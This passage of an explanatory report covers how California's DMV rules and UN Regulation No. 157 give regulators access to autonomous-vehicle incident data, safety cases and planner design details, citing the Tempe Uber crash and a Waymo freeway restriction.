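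A planner that brakes too little won't appear in the braking data. In Tempe, Uber's car slowed by about 2 m/s in the last 1.2 seconds before it hit the woman, so the event would have fallen below the braking threshold and appeared only as a crash. The speed limit requirement also excludes much city driving. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected that the city has had more automated driving than anywhere else in California but has virtually no roads that qualify.

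An earlier draft would have required companies applying to expand their driverless testing to describe all the factors that contributed to each braking event and what they had done about the cause. This requirement was close to the first and third audit questions, whether engineers could locate the fault and whether they repaired it. The DMV removed it because people would have had to collect and review the information by hand.

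### What the DMV can ask for

The DMV can still request explanations case by case. After a collision or a reported system failure, it may ask for data from the preceding 30 seconds, including the distance and relative speed of nearby objects, the braking and steering commands, and camera footage marked with what the software was tracking. This would often be enough to tell a perception fault from a fault in a later stage. If the software was tracking a pedestrian correctly but issued no braking command, the fault lies in prediction, planning or control.

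The DMV's list of examples doesn't include the trajectories the planner considered, their scores or the thresholds in force. The list isn't exhaustive, so the DMV could ask for them, but its staff would need to know they exist. The DMV can also request a full account of an incident, including the software version and the repair, and suspend a company's permit if it doesn't respond. The company may redact confidential business information from the public version, so outside researchers may learn little from it.

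Companies applying for a driverless testing permit must also describe their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover how the company tests its software and investigates root causes, and include examples of safety incidents it has dealt with. The DMV may show the description to outside experts, but companies don't have to submit all the evidence behind it. The DMV also dropped a proposal to require an updated version within 10 business days of a material change. SFMTA complained that the rules rely too much on general descriptions of how cars are designed to behave and not enough on documented performance. For example, San Francisco police officers still encounter automated cars that don't follow their hand signals.

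The DMV can act before it understands a fault. Its rules define an "imminent hazard" as a condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation could finish. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV used those words when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. A company can get a restriction lifted by submitting data that convinces the DMV it has dealt with the problem.

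### Access under UN rules

UN Regulation No. 157, which the European Union and Japan apply to automated lane-keeping systems, requires each car to have a recorder that stores events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Like a disengagement report, this log shows what happened and when, but not how the planner compared its options.

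The regulation gives authorities a better view of the design. Before approving a system, they receive documents explaining its functions and safety concept. The manufacturer can keep its confidential analysis on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it there. An inspector could then ask why a threshold has a particular value before any customer drives the car, although the public would not see the answer.
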